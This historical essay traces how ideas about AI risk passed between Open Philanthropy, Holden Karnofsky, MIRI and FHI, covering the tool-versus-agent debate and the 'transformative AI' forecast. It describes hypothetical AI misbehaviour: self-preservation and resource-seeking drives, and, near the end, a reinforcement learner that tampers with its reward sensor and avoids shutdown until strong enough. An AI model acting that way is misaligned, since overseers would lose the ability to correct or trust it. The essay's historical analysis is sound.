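# Which way intellectual influence ran between Open Philanthropy and earlier AI risk thinkers

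## Who were the funder and the earlier thinkers?

Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation in the United States that helped wealthy donors decide where to give. Its main donors were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A small group around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the blog LessWrong had worried about those dangers the longest. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, was unpersuaded by Yudkowsky's institute for years but later came to share much of its concern.

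Open Philanthropy may have developed its own position, which the rest of the field then adopted as it accepted the grants. Or it may have taken ideas that others had already published and stated them more formally, with numbered premises and probabilities. To tell which happened, or whether both did, we need to know who the parties were and what they had written by the time Open Philanthropy entered the field.

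### The earlier thinkers

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. MIRI states that the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, on this account, Yudkowsky realised that such a machine might not share human values, and the institute moved most of its research to what the field now calls alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on the field's donors and culture, date the change to 2005. The documents favour the earlier date, at least for Yudkowsky himself, since the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety* dates version 1.0 of his "Creating Friendly AI" to June 2001. The institute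 changed its name in January 2013, a month after Singularity University acquired its conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to a new name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations.

Bostrom came to similar questions through the same online circles. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an internet community of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to radically improve human biology and extend lifespans), as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. By 2001 he was studying existential risks. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin.

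At first, AI was one of several interests at FHI. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of Bostrom's earliest hires, describes a heavy focus on the ethics of human enhancement in the first years. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

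According to Sandberg, FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School at Oxford (60%), the reinsurance company Amlin (20%) and private donors (20%). Open Philanthropy later became the institute's most important funder, but it made its two major grants, £1.6 million and £13.3 million, in 2017 and 2018, so it did not pay for *Superintelligence*.

A readership formed around both institutes. The group blog Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006. Sandberg counts it as FHI outreach, while *Timeline of AI safety* credits the economist Robin Hanson. The two attributions hardly conflict, since Hanson was an FHI research associate. Yudkowsky wrote there about human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and the community blog LessWrong grew out of his posts. Its readers and writers came to call themselves rationalists. Campos and Schiff describe their culture as an outgrowth of transhumanism,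 with high standards for debate and a liking for quantitative calculation, even on ethical questions.

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to do as much good as possible with money and careers, took its name in 2011 and drew on the same people. Toby Ord, one of its founders, was a senior researcher at FHI. Sandberg reports that effective altruists took existential risk seriously partly because of FHI, and that they in turn influenced FHI, which began to choose topics by asking where its work would make the most difference.

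### The funder

Karnofsky came from charity evaluation. In the mid-2000s he and seven friends, who all worked in finance, spent their spare time researching where to donate, and they found that foundations would not share what they knew. In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell as a full-time project, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. Its staff recommended charities, mostly in global health and poverty, based on published evidence.

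*Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky 2011), published on 8 September 2011, introduced a side project that would use about a quarter of GiveWell's research time to look for giving opportunities of any form in any sector. Donors had committed at least $1 million in advance. The announcement did not mention AI. Tuna and Moskovitz, who were setting up their foundation Good Ventures, met GiveWell's staff that year, and the meeting led to the partnership behind GiveWell Labs, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. The staff compared causes by how important a problem was, how much others neglected it, and how much progress money could make on it. They began to explore global catastrophic risks in 2013.

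Later changes were mostly to the funder's name and legal form. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, according to a note on GiveWell's blog. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 and dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019. Karnofsky left in April 2024. The organization became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, having directed more than $4 billion in grants by then.

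GiveWell Labs had its own method for ranking problems, but anyone who applied it to AI also needed an estimate of the danger. In 2011, most of the people offering one belonged to the circles around MIRI and FHI.

### Three ideas already in print

The oldest idea that the funder would later share is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human ability would soon lie far behind. Good thought that people would then never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in 1993. Writers on AI now use "takeoff" for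 the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "timelines" for forecasts of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Bostrom gave an early timeline in a 1997 paper, where he expected enough computing power for human-level AI to become available between 2004 and 2024.

Good's proviso points to another idea, that a very capable machine need not have benign goals. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had published a similar warning in 1960. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) combined the two ideas. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, would be the most important invention ever made and would bring explosive progress in every scientific field, but that its makers might fail to give it "the supergoal of philanthropy". They could fail on purpose, by building it to serve only themselves,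 or by mistake. The standard example of such a mistake is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It destroys humanity, without malice, by using up the resources people need to survive. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro added a general reason for worry, arguing that any sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and acquiring resources.

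The remaining idea is about which causes should come first. In his early papers, starting with one in 2002, Bostrom defined and classified existential risks, which are events that would drive humanity extinct or permanently destroy its potential. In "Astronomical Waste" he argued that the future could hold so much happiness that any delay in reaching it loses an enormous amount of value. If so, losing the whole future is worse than any delay, and reducing even a small chance of losing it can outrank nearly every other good cause. This conclusion depends on giving great weight to future people, which many moral philosophers dispute. Bostrom's fullest statement of the priority claim, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", appeared in 2013, after GiveWell Labs had opened, but the argument was about a decade old by then.

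Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed much of this while in contact with each other. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote a chapter for the accompanying book. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter he and Bostrom wrote together, discusses the problem of machines more intelligent than people. Campos and Schiff describe *Superintelligence* as drawing largely on ideas from members of both MIRI and FHI, after more than a decade of discussion on mailing lists. That seems right for the book as a whole, but it doesn't establish who came up with which ideas.

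It is hard to settle whether Bostrom or Yudkowsky first described the paperclip maximizer. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), which seems to preserve an old wording of LessWrong's reference entry, credits Bostrom's 2003 paper with the first description. A later wording of the entry credited conversations between the two men around 2003, and its edit history shows that editors replaced this with a version that credits Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians' mailing list. Yudkowsky has also said that many readers took the story to be about people who gave an AI the wrong instruction, when he meant an AI whose internal processes settle on a goal that nobody chose. The two men may therefore have used the same example for different arguments, in which case priority has to be settled separately for each. The dispute matters less for the question about the funder, because on either account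 the example was in circulation eight years before GiveWell Labs.

### Four meanings of "influence"

The claim "MIRI influenced Open Philanthropy" can mean several things, and a person can believe one of them but not another. Originating an idea means being the first to have it, or in practice the first on record. Accepting it means coming to believe it and acting on the belief. Formalizing it means turning an informal argument into numbered premises, a quantitative model or stated probabilities. Spreading it means bringing it to people who had not heard of it, by writing, teaching, hiring or paying others to work on it.

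Omohundro's 2008 work has the best claim to being the first scholarly argument that almost any advanced AI would seek to preserve itself and gather resources, whatever its final goal, though *Timeline of AI safety* lists a 1977 novel, *The Adolescence of P-1*, whose computer worm behaves this way. Bostrom formalized the idea in a 2012 journal paper as the instrumental convergence thesis, alongside the orthogonality thesis, which denies that high intelligence guarantees good goals. In his own summary, Sandberg likewise writes that FHI "formalized many discussions" in the young AI safety community. *Superintelligence*, which Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised, was largely responsible for spreading the idea to the public. *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, but that funding decision does not reveal which argument persuaded whom.

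Formalizing an idea is hard to separate from originating one. An analyst who turns an informal worry that AI may arrive soon into a model must define what is to arrive and choose a number for each quantity, and some of those choices may be new even when the worry is old. One such choice is Open Philanthropy's own term "transformative AI", for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A report can therefore contribute new definitions and numbers while taking its question and main argument from someone else.

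### What can serve as evidence

Dated documents are the firmest evidence. A 2003 paper proves that its author had an idea by 2003, but not that nobody had it earlier or that a later writer read it. Resemblance between two texts is weak evidence of influence. In 2013, a MIRI writer found that the analysis of advanced AI's risks in legal scholar Richard Posner's 2004 book was consistent with the basic points of Bostrom and Yudkowsky but apparently independent of them. Secondary works can also get dates wrong. Campos and Schiff date FHI's founding to 2003 and *Superintelligence* to 2013, but FHI's own history gives 2005 and 2014.

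People's own accounts include things that documents leave out, such as private conversations and what finally changed a mind, but they are hard to check, and all the parties here have an interest in how the story is told. MIRI claims to have been the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem, and to have played a central part in building the field. Coefficient Giving (2025) writes that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards. Both claims could be true if MIRI originated the work and the funder made it grow, but each party has an obvious reason to prefer its own version, and Ough credits the first major funding to Musk's donation to FHI. Statements that go against the speaker's own interest deserve more trust. Examples are MIRI's admission that it set out to hasten smarter-than-human AI, and Sandberg's that, on many of FHI's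 topics, associates outside the institute did most of the field building.

Citations and acknowledgements show that an author knew a work, but not that it changed the author's mind, since writers also cite out of courtesy or to borrow authority. A missing citation is even weaker evidence about influence, because members of this community traded ideas on mailing lists for years before anyone wrote them up.

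Careers can be traced more exactly. Jan Leike worked at FHI, became head of alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. A career like his shows contact between institutions but not which way ideas passed between them, because an employer may hire someone who already agrees with it.

Grants come with exact sums and dates. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI at over $14.7 million by July 2022. But a donor may fund work it doubts, and a recipient has a reason to speak well of the donor. That incentive affects the histories too, because the magazine that published Ough's article discloses funding from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy had been the most important funder of the institute Sandberg was writing about.

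Most of these problems are smaller when a person wrote something down before the later story existed. Karnofsky did so in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", which he posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, eight months after announcing GiveWell Labs.

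## Why did the funder's co-founder change his mind about AI risk?

When Karnofsky posted that essay, he had known the Singularity Institute's ideas for five years. In 2007 he met several people from the circle around Overcoming Bias, including Michael Vassar, who later became the institute's president, and Carl Shulman, who later worked there. They told him about Yudkowsky's views on AI and pointed him to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". Karnofsky (2016) recalled his reaction in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long personal document he wrote after the Open Philanthropy Project had made AI risk a priority.

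He accepted much of the case from the start. He thought extremely powerful AI was possible in principle, that it could transform society, and that nobody had a particular reason to expect it to have benign goals. But he felt unqualified to judge the institute's work, so he relied on a rule of thumb that if almost nobody with relevant expertise supports an important idea, the experts probably have a good argument against it that they have not bothered to write down. The institute's staff also seemed to think they might build a human-level AI themselves, well ahead of anyone else, which made him trust them less.

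### Early exchanges, 2010 and 2011

GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post by Karnofsky, is consistent with what he remembered. He wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but that he didn't see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. He added that he knew the subject only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Vassar, so everything he knew about AI risk in June 2010 came from the earlier thinkers.

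In the comments, Karnofsky argued with the philosopher Nick Beckstead about "Pascal's Mugging", a term from the Singularity Institute's own circle for demanding a sacrifice by pointing to an enormous stake when nobody has any real idea how improbable the story is. Beckstead compared reducing existential risk to voting. A voter in an American swing state has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people would call voting a mugging. He thought cutting existential risk by 1% would matter more than a good election result, so a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so, an expected cut of one in a billion, could also be worth paying for. Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't bother him if he trusted the numbers. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, but he had no number at all for the institute's chance of success.

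In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff. According to his notes (Karnofsky 2011), he told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI would be an existential risk, but he doubted that they had the right team. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had few achievements that outsiders could recognise, and he suggested that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to produce something useful along the way, such as translation software. The staff answered that publishing knowledge of how to build general AI might bring the danger closer. They also told him about Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had become a donor after spending several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal of their ideas and finding none. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

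Karnofsky's 2011 phone call with Tallinn, and the emails that followed in May and June, did not change his mind (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, a scientist who would later co-found the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and doubted that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to whatever people eventually built. Tallinn put the probability that an AI disaster would kill humanity at a double-digit percentage. Karnofsky compared the Singularity Institute's research to designing Facebook before the Internet existed. On 18 May he told Tallinn he would change his mind if he saw either a persuasive argument on the substance or a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did.

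Afterwards Karnofsky concluded that they disagreed mostly about philosophy and how people would use AI, and much less about computer science. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011) reproduces his explanation. Friends in technical fields often found his main objection intuitive when he described it, and he came to suspect that the silent experts had the same objection but hadn't voiced it.

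### The 2012 essay

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it and made three objections to its reasoning. He posted this only on LessWrong because he thought everyone interested would see it there.

He argued that no theory of friendliness could make an all-powerful AI safe enough to switch on. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a proof that the institute's AI was friendly, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out first. He also thought the institute's forecast depended on a sudden jump to a machine better than people at everything. He expected software to improve one field at a time and give people better tools for thinking about the problem, so work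 done in 2012 would probably be irrelevant. Finally, he objected that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI.

When explaining why he wouldn't fund the institute, he also wrote that advanced AI might be a long way off, might be less powerful than the institute expected, or might prefer to trade with humans rather than attack them. But he conceded that he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been his only objections.

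The rest of the essay was about the organisation. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, somebody had stolen $118,803 from it. Karnofsky thought its staff believed they were more rational than other people without the achievements to justify it, and spent too much time on blog posts and rationality training. He still called the reduction of catastrophic risks a promising cause that GiveWell Labs would investigate, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

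### The dispute over tools and agents

Karnofsky's model for safer AI was Google Maps. The program compares routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky proposed that a far more general AI could work the same way. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would best maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can choose the display if they can separate the calculation from what follows, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this.

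He thought such a tool would have no goals and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. People could test it safely and even ask it how to build a friendly agent. It differed from the "Oracle AI" that writers at the institute and FHI had already discussed, which answers questions but has goals of its own and has to be kept in a box. He complained that nobody had published an argument for why advanced AI must be an agent. People had often referred him to Omohundro's 2008 paper, but it defined an AI as a system with goals, which assumed the point in dispute.

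Tallinn had already replied in their emails that anyone with such a tool could turn it into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program, which would repeatedly ask the tool for the best next step towards some goal and carry out each answer. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but he thought that no sensible owner would want to do it, and that a greedy owner would use the tool to seize power and ignore research on friendliness anyway. Later events have supported Tallinn on this point, since the agents that AI companies now sell are largely language models running in this kind of loop, with permission to use other software.

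Yudkowsky (2012) answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, with contributions from Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and from Shulman. His main argument was that a tool sounds safe only while people describe it in English. Karnofsky had sketched a program that would predict the result of every possible action, but no program can do this for a hard problem. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check what a series of moves does, yet it took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20. A tool that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. The plans it found would depend on how it searched as well as on what its user asked for.

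Displaying the plan is also harder than it sounds. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, its reason is a tree of billions of positions that nobody can read. A tool's makers might therefore require it to give explanations that people understand and that turn out to be accurate. Yudkowsky used an example from a LessWrong commenter to show how this can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, so the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction was accurate.

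Yudkowsky also argued that the idea was not obvious enough to fault the institute for leaving it out. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not treated tools as the obvious solution, and neither had I. J. Good. A great deal of software, from a car's fuel control to automated share trading, acts without asking anyone. Yudkowsky argued that either design would need specialists in AI safety, because only they could compare the risks.

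Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more exact proposal, based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about it, but couldn't carry it out. People would examine the policy, adjust the goal and try again until the results looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only what its own sensors will register, by adding up the predictions of a huge number of programs. He said its makers couldn't tell how those programs represented the outside world, and couldn't give AIXI a goal about anything outside its sensors.

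Yudkowsky argued more convincingly than Karnofsky about whether tools would be easy to make safe. But he didn't show that advanced AI must be an agent, which Karnofsky had asked the institute to argue, and he acknowledged that a tool might be the best design. Karnofsky doesn't list Yudkowsky's reply among the things that changed his mind.

### What the institute changed

Muehlhauser read a draft of the essay before Karnofsky published it. He commented that some of Karnofsky's complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, and that the others were incorrect but had not yet been answered clearly in writing. He put the argument about tools in the second group. Karnofsky printed the comment at the top of the essay and counted it in the institute's favour.

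Muehlhauser posted a long list of improvements in a comment under the essay. The institute now had a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a working donor database and several people who regularly checked the bank accounts. He admitted that much of this came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He also admitted that when he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisors, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

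However, the list compares the institute before Muehlhauser joined the staff in September 2011 with the institute in May 2012, so the essay can't have caused these changes. Karnofsky's earlier criticism may have helped. In August 2011, a commenter on his exchange with Tallinn wrote that he was helping the institute publish a strategic plan and a clearer case for its work, but that there were better reasons to do this than looking good to charity evaluators.

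The essay most clearly affected what the institute published. Yudkowsky replied to it in June and Muehlhauser replied at greater length in July, publicly defending positions that the institute had mostly left unstated. The essay also reached the institute's own supporters, since it became the most upvoted article LessWrong had ever had, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a biographical entry on the Alignment Forum.

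By October 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, was running technical workshops, and Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his own next task was to describe open problems in friendly AI as quickly as possible, according to the transcript published as Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). This answered Karnofsky's complaint that the staff spent their time on other things. But Karnofsky had noted in 2012 that the institute was already moving its rationality training to a separate group, so his criticism probably strengthened a change that Muehlhauser had begun.

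### Waiting for a rebuttal, 2013 to 2015

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. He had assumed their field had good reasons for ignoring MIRI. His friends gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested, or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risk.

Meanwhile Karnofsky and his staff were consulting the earlier thinkers. In September 2013 two GiveWell analysts interviewed Shulman, by then a research associate at FHI, about the likelihood of catastrophic risks and the moral importance of future generations (GiveWell, *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013*, 2013). The following January Karnofsky discussed the same subjects with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. He told them that he cared about global catastrophic risks and saw no need for a sharp line between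 these and existential risks (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, *conversation on existential risk*, 2014). In emails from the same months, which Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) edited into a dialogue, he conceded that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future, and explained that he had found his own state of mind hard to convey.

GiveWell Labs began a brief investigation of AI risk that January and talked to a few AI researchers. In June 2014 Karnofsky wrote that he was trying to find out why so few people were working on the problem. Others might be justifiably confident that nobody needed to act yet, or they might be neglecting something useful. He guessed it was neglect and hoped to make the cause a priority.

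*Superintelligence* came out the next month. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though Bostrom stated it more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky's friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He read the published criticisms, including some by AI researchers, and found none of them compelling. He also didn't see any researcher use Karnofsky's own argument about tools.

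Karnofsky calls this his "most dramatic update" on the question of the missing experts. He had thought they were silent because they had strong counterarguments. He expected them to make those counterarguments once a prominent book gave them a reason to speak, and when they did not, he concluded that the counterarguments probably didn't exist. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a researcher who thought the subject silly might have ignored the book as well. It also required Karnofsky to decide for himself that the criticisms were weak, although in 2011 he had told the institute that his intuitions didn't matter much because he knew so little about AI research.

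Karnofsky paused the investigation when he heard that the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, was planning a conference in Puerto Rico for early 2015. The Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs) planned to send representatives. He didn't treat the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, since its wording was broad. But the reports he received convinced him that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been wrong.

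By early 2015 he believed that the alignment problem was a real risk and that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the issues than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. Their lack of credentials had worried him, but they were now the closest thing to experts he could find. He got the arguments from them, but he changed his mind because of how other people responded to those arguments.

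This did not settle what to fund, because the attention that had convinced Karnofsky might have convinced other donors too, and Elon Musk had just made a large gift to the Future of Life Institute. During 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project helped fund the institute's research grants and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field, and Karnofsky came to expect transformative AI sooner. In 2016 he argued that AI risk was an outstanding cause for philanthropy. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), the official summary of his longer account, he called his change of view a major factor in the organisation's decision to work on AI risk.

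### The other causes he lists

Progress in machine learning deserves more weight in explaining Karnofsky's change of mind than he gives it. In his 2011 emails he told Tallinn that a program could teach itself a specialised skill like chess by trial and error, but he found it hard to imagine general intelligence emerging this way, since the program would seem to need a perfect simulation of the real world. He pointed out that even the best chess programs had come from people writing the right algorithm. Then deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn a reward, became the most exciting parts of the field. He recognised that reinforcement learning might make agents much easier to build than tools, and that both methods make it very hard to find out why a program does what it does.

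His case for tools had depended on these two assumptions, both of which Yudkowsky and Tallinn had disputed. Karnofsky came to agree with them after watching the technology, so although the argument came from their circle, the evidence did not. This cause is easier to check than most of the others because the emails show what he believed before.

Shulman's influence is harder to date. Karnofsky says he was particularly impressed by Shulman's reasoning, and that Shulman read the literature with a critical eye similar to GiveWell's. But Karnofsky had known Shulman since 2007 without accepting his views on AI, and Shulman had contributed to the reply that failed to persuade Karnofsky in 2012. Karnofsky seems to have come to trust him more. Once he thought the community had been proved right on one unlikely subject, he was readier to believe that its members had thought carefully about others.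 Reading history also helped, because he was surprised by how often thinkers like Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had used simple logic to reach conclusions that now look prescient.

MIRI's better management can explain only a small part of Karnofsky's change of mind. In 2012 he had kept his doubts about the organisation separate from his view of the cause, and good management doesn't make a charity's theory of AI more likely to be true. The improvement probably made him more willing to listen.

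Karnofsky calls his changing social circle a "relatively minor" factor. By 2016 he shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at FHI and now worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, and he says Beckstead was one source of his exposure to the community's views. He describes his other housemates as sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved in it. Beckstead had been making the case for existential risk to him since the 2010 blog post, and both Beckstead and Amodei had commented on a draft of the 2012 essay. GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. Bruce Alberts on January 29, 2014* (2014) lists Amodei as GiveWell's scientific advisor. Karnofsky therefore knew some of the same people both while he was a sceptic and while he was changing his mind. This counts against the idea that new acquaintances converted him, though he may have listened to old ones differently once he lived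 and worked with them.

### The limits of a self-written account

Karnofsky can't know what he would have believed without the developments he remembers noticing. The technical progress, the book, the conference and the move to San Francisco all happened within about two years, and no record separates their effects. In June 2014, before *Superintelligence* appeared, he said he was already leaning towards the cause, so the book's reception may have confirmed a change that was well under way.

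His memory also differs from his own records in places. He says he learned after 2013 that key staff at MIRI and FHI make little use of Pascal's Mugging arguments, citing a 2014 conversation with MIRI. But MIRI's staff had told him in February 2011 that they rejected such arguments, and he repeated the point in the 2012 essay. He may have meant that he came to believe the staff, or that he only later heard their positive reasons for thinking the risk was high.

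He also had a motive to credit new evidence rather than new friends, since he was explaining a decision to spend a large donor's money on a cause he had publicly doubted, and evidence is the more respectable reason. He considered whether he had resisted the ideas out of stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people. He said it didn't feel that way, but that he knew of no good way to assess it. Much of his evidence about what AI researchers thought came from friends he doesn't name, so nobody else can check it.

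Karnofsky's change of mind was not fully independent of the people who had produced the ideas about AI risk. Tallinn, the Singularity Institute donor who had argued with him in 2011, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference. Tallinn had also run much the same test years before Karnofsky did, looking around the Bay Area for a rebuttal and finding none. Karnofsky heard about that search in February 2011 and remained a sceptic. His account does not explain why the same result persuaded him in 2015, but the most likely reason is that he had now looked for himself.

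## What did the funder decline to take from MIRI?

By 2015 Karnofsky had accepted that MIRI was right about the problem, but he and his colleagues still had to decide what they thought of the kind of machine MIRI worried about, how likely it thought a disaster was, and the research it proposed. They answered in 2016, in two posts on why AI risk had become a priority and in a long account of their first grant to MIRI.

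### A broader target than superintelligence

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" and defined it twice. The rough definition compares it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He arrived at this by asking which developments in history had mattered most and whether AI could match them, much as the funder compared causes by importance.

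The detailed definition covers three cases, any of which is enough. In the first, AI systems, unaided, do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a transition. In the second, they perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people. In the third, a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition. Karnofsky admitted that this still left plenty of room for judgment.

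Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term than Bostrom's "superintelligence," which had to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. A superintelligence would almost certainly be transformative, but so might a system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments. He included such systems because their benefits and risks could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. His forecast also depended on there being many routes to transformative AI, some of which didn't require copying everything the human brain does.

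The new term, "transformative AI," kept the high stakes of the older argument without the intelligence explosion that Good and Bostrom had relied on. AI counts as transformative if it changes the world a great deal, by whatever route, so a reader who thought an intelligence explosion absurd could still take the idea seriously. Karnofsky acknowledged that the post's ideas overlapped with other people's arguments, and said he wanted to lay out the versions he endorsed.

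Many readers thought Open Philanthropy's definition of "transformative AI" described a smaller change than it did. Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, was working for Open Philanthropy when he wrote a later note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, which blamed the misreading on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, and he used "transformative" to mean a change as large as the one that followed the first industrial revolution.

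### Where the forecast came from

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought this estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He would probably have kept AI risk as a focus area without this belief, but he would not have given it such high priority.

Some of Karnofsky's evidence came from the earlier thinkers. The survey he found most useful was by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who had asked prominent AI researchers when a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year by which they gave this a 10% chance was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Muehlhauser had reviewed this and other surveys for the funder. But Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff, and he gave the surveys little weight.

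He relied more on three technical advisors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he names in the surviving part of Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They were early-career machine learning researchers and close friends of his, whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. With three other young researchers, they were compiling a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not. The list did not seem especially long, and none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's estimates implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

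Recent results made this easier to believe. In a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. The same general method, deep learning, was also improving speech recognition and had helped a program defeat one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky thought deep learning plus one to three breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough. In 2012 he had expected software to improve one field at a time. He now considered it an open question whether progress would need many specialised insights or only a few general ones. Evidence from machine learning had moved him towards the institute's view on this point.

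He also explained how this differed from Pascal's Mugging. In 2010 he had refused to act on a probability that nobody could estimate. By 2016 he felt able to tell a 10% chance from a 5% one, and he gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. His investigation could also have lowered his estimate, for example if the advisors' list of problems had been longer.

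An outsider could check very little of this, since the list was unpublished and the conversations were private. Karnofsky acknowledged this and did not expect the post to convince anyone who lacked similar advisors. The forecast's 20 years end in 2036. AI has not yet caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* still directs readers to the forecast.

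### The same danger, at lower odds

In the other post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky divided the worst dangers into accidents and misuse. His example of an accident involved reinforcement learning, which DeepMind had used to build a program that plays Atari games for the highest score. A more capable program with access to the real world might find that it could get more reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and by avoiding being switched off. It might not do so until it was powerful enough to succeed, so it could pass every test before then.

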